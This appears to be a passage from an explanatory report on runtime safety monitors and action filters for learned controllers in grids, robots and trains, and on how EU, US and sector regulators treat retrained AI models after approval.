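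Damare and colleagues use a function of the same kind, called a barrier certificate, for systems with more variables. The monitor estimates the function's value one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible error of that estimate. It takes control from the neural network if the result is zero or less, or if the state is too close to the edge of the range for which the error limit holds. It returns control once the function's value is large enough that another switch is unlikely within the next few steps.

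They tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar inverter, which had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts. To test when the monitor would switch, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched at 0.4921 kilovolts, about three steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded the upper limit of 0.4944.

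With only the solar panels connected, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback controller. The researchers searched 100,000 starting states in each of three grid configurations for inputs that would mislead the network, and found 19 in total. All 19 led to violations when the network ran alone, but the monitor prevented every violation. The monitor's equations matched the simulated grid closely, with an average voltage difference of at most 0.12%.

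### A test on a physical robot

In a more recent test, the equations matched the real system less well. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used Simplex to keep a delivery robot within 1 metre of its path. The fallback was a simple path-following controller with two settings, one faster and one with a larger recoverable region. For each setting, the researchers spent about 100 minutes of computation in advance to find the positions and headings from which the robot could recover on paths of different curvature. As the robot drove, the monitor estimated the range of curvatures on the path ahead and accepted only states that were recoverable for every curvature in that range.

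Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted where the proposed action would take the robot and checked whether the robot could recover from that state. The researchers created faults by making the main controller steer the wrong way. The table shows the robot's largest deviation from the path, in metres, for each length of time the monitor predicted ahead.

| Prediction | Simulation with the monitor's own equations | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, circular path | Physical robot, circular paths |
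|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 seconds | – | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 seconds | – | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 seconds | – | 0.47 | 0.68 |

When the equations were exact, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within 1 metre in all 4,000 simulated runs. On the physical robot, the same rule allowed deviations of more than 11 metres. The monitor's equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so it switched too late for the robot to recover.

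Predicting further ahead compensated for these effects by making the monitor switch earlier. With a prediction time of 0.75 seconds, the monitor intervened 70 times and there were no violations. If the interventions were independent, this rules out a violation rate above about 4% with 95% confidence. This is evidence from testing and no longer a proof, because the researchers chose the prediction time by trial. They plan to include wheel slip and motor delays in the equations so that they can prove how large the margin has to be.

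The researchers also drove the robot along an urban test track using a neural network that had learned from a human driver. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, with about one short intervention per run. They used a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, although in the earlier tests only 0.75 seconds had prevented violations in every configuration. The monitor took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst.

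### Filters that block or change an action

An action filter checks each action against a known constraint and changes only those that would break it. One common type limits how quickly the spare distance h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −k · h

The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In the train example with k = 0.1 per second, it would accept the acceleration of 0.5 m/s² if h is at least 650 metres. At 200 metres, it would replace the acceleration with gentle braking at 0.4 m/s². It therefore acts earlier than the Simplex monitor but less abruptly. Jäger and colleagues warn that such filters can switch rapidly on and off near the boundary, and that the calculation may find no permitted action or take too long.

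Filters could be useful where operators can't inspect every controller. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) explains that grid operators judge new equipment by its worst-case behavior, while manufacturers may not want to reveal how their controllers work. A filter could enforce the operator's limits without access to those details.

A filter can simulate each switching action proposed for a power grid and reject it if a line would overload. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tested this on a simulated grid with 14 substations after a line outage. A learned agent lasted an average of 50 steps without the filter and 158 with it, out of a maximum of 200. But the highest line loading with the filter still averaged 114% of the limit. An outage can overload another line before the agent acts, and rejecting actions doesn't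 remove that overload. The filter replaced each rejected action with doing nothing, which isn't a safe fallback when the grid is already overloaded.

The paper is weak evidence for the size of the improvement. It averages only 20 runs, and it gives the filter's limit as 100% of line capacity in one place and 98% in another. The filter checked only one step ahead, so it could accept an action that caused an overload later.

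### When the monitor's own model is out of date

Operators often update a learned controller because conditions have changed, and the same change can make the monitor's model wrong. Suppose wet leaves on the rails reduce the train's braking from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s². The monitor still switches 1,065 metres before the signal, but the train now needs 1,333 metres to stop, so it passes the signal at 18 metres per second (65 km/h). Retraining the learned controller wouldn't correct the monitor's switching point.

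The microgrid has a similar problem. Damare and colleagues derived a separate barrier certificate for each configuration of the grid. When they disconnected the diesel generator during a run, the neural network kept the voltage within range. The test measured only the network's performance, so it doesn't show that the switching rule for the old configuration was still valid.

Adding a margin for model error helps only up to a point. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter based on a learned model. The filter protected a simulated drone, for which h stayed positive, but it was effectively inactive throughout training on two simulated walking and running robots, where the model's errors were large. An operator who knew only that a filter was installed would have overestimated the protection.

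The table compares what each method requires in advance and how a change in conditions can defeat it.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Possible failure after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Certified parameter region | Old test cases whose answers are still correct | Every permitted model gives an outdated answer |
| Simplex | A verified fallback controller and a model of how the system responds to it | The monitor switches too late, or the fallback can't recover the system |
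| Action filter | A known constraint, a model of each action's effect and at least one safe action | The filter accepts a harmful action, blocks a useful one or has no safe action to offer |

An engineer can watch for such failures by comparing the monitor's predictions with what happens next. If the robot is repeatedly further from its path than predicted, the monitor can switch to the fallback controller earlier while someone investigates. But normal operation may not reveal the error that matters. A train that brakes gently on wet rails can slow down as predicted and show a lack of grip only when it brakes hard. Regularly testing the fallback controller under current conditions would provide better evidence, where this is safe.

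On a power grid, one outdated model can also affect several safeguards at once. If the grid model records an open coupler as closed, an agent trained on that model, the simulations used to test the agent and the filter that checks its actions can all contain the same error. Protection relays that respond to the measured current in a line do not depend on that record.

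## What regulators allow to change after approval

An operator who retrains a model also needs to know whether the law still treats it as the same system. If the law treats it as a new system, it may need another assessment, even if it did well in testing. The European Union's AI Act has explicit rules on this, which cover some of the software that runs power grids. The most developed procedure for approving changes in advance is the one for medical devices in the United States.

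### Which infrastructure systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among other things. The provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, must meet them.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives transport as an example of critical infrastructure, but the only form of transport in point 2 is road traffic.

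*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A model that warns of grid instability after a fault would probably qualify, because a missed warning could contribute to a blackout, but a demand forecast used only for trading probably would not.

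A tool can be high-risk even if it only advises. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission considers human involvement irrelevant to the classification in its draft guidelines of May 2026. A provider can still classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only prepares material for someone else's assessment. The provider must document that judgement, and an authority can overrule it.

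Under Article 43(2) of the AI Act, providers of safety components for critical infrastructure perform their own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. This procedure is called internal control. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess them. The Act therefore doesn't require outside approval of a grid-security model before its first use, although authorities can examine it later.

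The Act mostly leaves rail and aviation to their own laws. The EU's railway interoperability directive is listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI safety components in Section B products. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components. The existing aviation authorities still assess systems and enforce the rules.

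The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III uses, including electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products covered by Annex I, within the limits above for Section B |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

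Other systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This gives a grid operator a reason not to update an old system, even if the update would make it safer.

### When an update is a substantial modification

Article 3(23), which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, defines a substantial modification. The definition applies to changes made after a system's release and has this structure:

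substantial modification = not planned in the initial assessment AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the provider may not have to repeat the whole assessment. According to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's advice on EU product rules, the provider doesn't have to redo tests and documents on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. It may be hard to show which aspects of a neural network are unaffected.

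Article 43(4) also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant, but it sets no numerical limits.

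This rule may not cover a model that an engineer retrains once a month. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't clearly fit a new version that a person trains, tests and releases. The provider can instead rely on the definition itself, because retraining planned in the initial assessment does not meet the definition's first condition.

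The recital also refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, while Article 3(23) applies only if compliance "is affected". The article is binding, and the recital only helps to interpret it. But a provider who reads the article narrowly risks a dispute with an authority that gives more weight to the recital.

If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) also requires its provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. The overload warnings that removed their own evidence seem to be a feedback loop of this kind. The requirement still applies when the provider plans the retraining in advance.

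For systems released before the Act's rules applied, Recital 177 treats a "significant change" in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But these systems have no initial conformity assessment under the Act, so their providers can't point to changes planned in one.

A grid operator can also become a provider by substantially modifying a model it bought. The original provider then owes the operator the help specified in the European Union's Omnibus, including technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

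According to Schnurr, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines from May deal only with classification. Schnurr considers routine retraining on new data of the same kind an ambiguous case, and suggests that the forthcoming guidelines list which changes count as substantial and which do not.

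Schnurr also warns that a very broad definition of substantial modification would discourage providers from improving their systems. To keep small updates from going unreviewed, Schnurr proposes considering a periodic check of whether they add up to a substantial modification. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the conclusions.

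### A grid-security model retrained every month

Suppose a company supplies a neural network that predicts whether a regional grid would stay stable after a fault. When the network gives a warning, an operator decides what to do. The company wants to retrain the network every month without a new conformity assessment each time.

The table uses invented numbers to show what the initial assessment could specify. This is one reasonable way to meet Annex IV.

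| Subject | What the company specifies |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Only the network's parameters change. Its structure, inputs and warning threshold stay fixed. |
| Training data | The last 24 months of operating conditions, with simulated faults, plus a fixed set of emergencies |
| Permitted conditions | Load between 60% and 120% of normal, and at most two lines out of service |
| Required performance | At most 1% missed instabilities and 5% false alarms for each of five types of fault |
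| Comparison with the original | No new misses among 300 stored emergencies that the originally assessed version handled correctly |
| Feedback loops | Labels come from simulations without the operators' interventions, so a prevented blackout still counts as unstable. |
| Failed candidate | The current version stays in use if it still meets the limits. Otherwise, operators use the slower simulation. |
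| Records | The parameters, data, test results and release date of every version |

The performance limits need to be absolute, not relative to the previous version. If each monthly update were allowed to raise the share of instabilities missed by 0.1 percentage points, that share could rise from 1% to 3.4% in 24 months without any update breaking the rule.

The limits also have to be achievable, and none of the adapted stability networks that Yang and colleagues tested would have met the 1% limit. Testing is less of an obstacle. To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the company needs to test 299 unstable cases for each type of fault, and the network must miss none of them. Simulating all 1,495 cases for the five types would take about an hour and a half at 3.5 seconds each, plus time for the stable cases needed to measure the false-alarm rate.

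Five events show how the plan would work:

| Month | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| April | The candidate passes every test. | The plan covers the update, so the company releases it. |
| May | The candidate misses 2% of instabilities. | The company rejects it, so the system in use doesn't change. |
| June | A new solar park sends power backwards through substations, and the company wants to retrain for this. | The plan doesn't cover these conditions. The company has to determine whether the retraining affects compliance. |
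| July | The company wants to add a new type of measurement as an input. | The plan doesn't cover this either, so the company has to make the same assessment. |
| August | The grid operator wants the network to open couplers without human approval. | The intended purpose changes, so this is a substantial modification. |

Under the definition, the company may need a new conformity assessment if it retrains the network for the solar park in June. If it leaves the network unchanged, there is no modification to assess, even if the solar park has made the network's predictions unreliable. The provider's separate duty under Article 72 to monitor the system after release therefore matters a great deal for frozen models.

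Another company's update can also cause problems. In an example from Schnurr, a vendor recalibrates a hospital's surgical risk score under a plan declared in advance, and the new scores fall outside the range for which other vendors validated the software that uses them. On a grid, a retrained demand forecast could likewise produce values outside the range for which the stability network was validated. The company should therefore also specify which forecasts the network may use and check their values after each update.

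A broader plan would cover more changes, but the company would have to show that the system stays compliant under all of them. Because the company does its own assessment, an overly broad plan might go unchallenged until an authority examines it.

The legal status of a trial can also be unclear. The Act exempts research and testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules. Schnurr points out that trying an updated version inside an existing service could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. A limited release at one substation could also count as either, so the company should settle the trial's legal basis before it starts.

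### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure, but only for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

Congress gave the procedure a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The statute is binding, while the guidance only recommends how to write a plan. It divides the plan into three parts:

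- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether the software will make them automatically or a person will make them.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It includes the criteria that an update has to meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers the effect of all the changes together.

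The grid plan above contains most of the first two parts but no impact assessment. To add one, the company would have to explain, for example, whether retraining for high solar output could worsen predictions on winter evenings, and what would happen if it later retrained for new batteries too.

The main difference from the AI Act's treatment of grids is that the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before the device reaches patients. In the EU, the company that supplies a grid-security model assesses its own plan.

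The FDA accepted a predetermined change control plan before section 515C existed. In February 2020, it authorised software from Caption Health that guides users in taking heart ultrasound images, and its 2021 action plan on AI highlighted the manufacturer's use of such a plan. This shows that a regulator can approve changes in advance. Showing that the later updates were safe would require data on how devices performed before and after them, including in rare cases.

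### Rules and advice in other sectors

Aviation, rail and nuclear regulators have binding rules on changes to approved systems. Most of these rules were not written for machine learning, and the documents specific to AI are mainly advice.

| Sector | Binding rules on changes | Advice on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | EU and US certification rules require approval for changes to an approved design. | EASA concept paper (2024); FAA roadmap (2024) |
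| EU air traffic services | Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | EASA concept paper (2024) |
| EU railways | Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 | – |
| US nuclear power | 10 CFR 50.59 | Joint paper by Canadian, British and US regulators (2024) |
| Operational technology | Depends on the sector | Multinational principles (December 2025) |

The concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that finish training before approval and whose parameters then stay fixed, which excludes models that learn in operation. In November 2025, the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which won't be binding unless the agency adopts them.

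In its roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Learned AI can in principle go through assurance as a fixed version, while learning AI needs assurance that covers its changes in operation. Neither authority's document bans learning in service. But an aircraft controller that updated itself every day would change the approved design each time, which fits poorly with rules that require approval for such changes.

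Air traffic services have a somewhat different procedure. Under the EU regulation, a provider must notify its authority of planned changes to its operational systems and assess their safety. The authority then decides whether to review the change before it takes effect. A provider that wanted to retrain a model regularly would therefore benefit from agreeing with its authority in advance on which retraining needs a review.

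Railway law asks whether a change is significant. The organisation proposing a change first checks whether it affects safety. If it does, the organisation judges its significance by six criteria:

- how severe the consequences of a failure could be
- how novel the change is
- how complex it is
- whether the organisation can monitor its effects and intervene
- whether it can reverse the change
- how the change adds to other recent safety-related changes that were not significant on their own

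Under rail law, a significant change requires a formal risk assessment and a review by an independent assessment body. For other safety-related changes, the organisation has to document its decision. Keeping the old version of a model ready for rollback makes an update easier to reverse, so it is less likely to count as significant. But twelve monthly updates can be significant together even if none is significant alone. Rail law already has a check on accumulated changes like the one Schnurr proposes for the AI Act.

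The US nuclear rule allows a power plant's operator to make some changes without prior approval. The operator must apply for approval if, for example, a change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions. Such an increase would be hard to rule out for a retrained neural network that performs a safety function, because its failures may be too rare to show up in tests. The joint paper from September 2024 recommends managing an AI system's risks throughout its life, but it creates no new way to get changes approved.

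In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as the switches in a substation. The agencies warn that models can become less accurate as conditions change. They recommend that people remain responsible for safety decisions, that operators be able to bypass an AI system that fails, and that large language models not be used to make safety decisions. Grid operators can use these principles to decide when to take a model out of service, but following them doesn't make an update legal under the AI Act.

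### Frozen models or changes approved in advance

The case for frozen models is that test evidence applies only to the version tested, so every update needs new tests. Investigators can also rerun a frozen model after an accident, and an attacker can't change its behaviour through later training data.

A frozen model may lose little accuracy if its inputs include recent measurements, as in the forecasts of French demand. But freezing does not protect against an abrupt change such as the 2020 lockdown.

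The case for approving changes in advance is that an outdated model can also be dangerous, and a full reassessment may take longer than the operator can safely wait. A plan for these changes also requires the provider to set acceptance limits before there is pressure to release a particular update. If the certification method suits the model, a certified parameter region could be one of these limits.

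A plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw. A forecaster who scheduled monthly retraining in 2019 would probably not have planned for a lockdown. The provider therefore needs a procedure for urgent unplanned updates, and the operator needs a fallback that works in the meantime.

For slow changes such as growth in solar power, it seems better to release a series of versions that stay frozen between releases, each tested against limits set in advance. Investigators can then still reproduce every decision. If a model updates itself between switching actions, nobody can test each version thoroughly before it acts. The provider would instead have to show that the updating procedure is safe, and such a proof is rarely available for a neural network.
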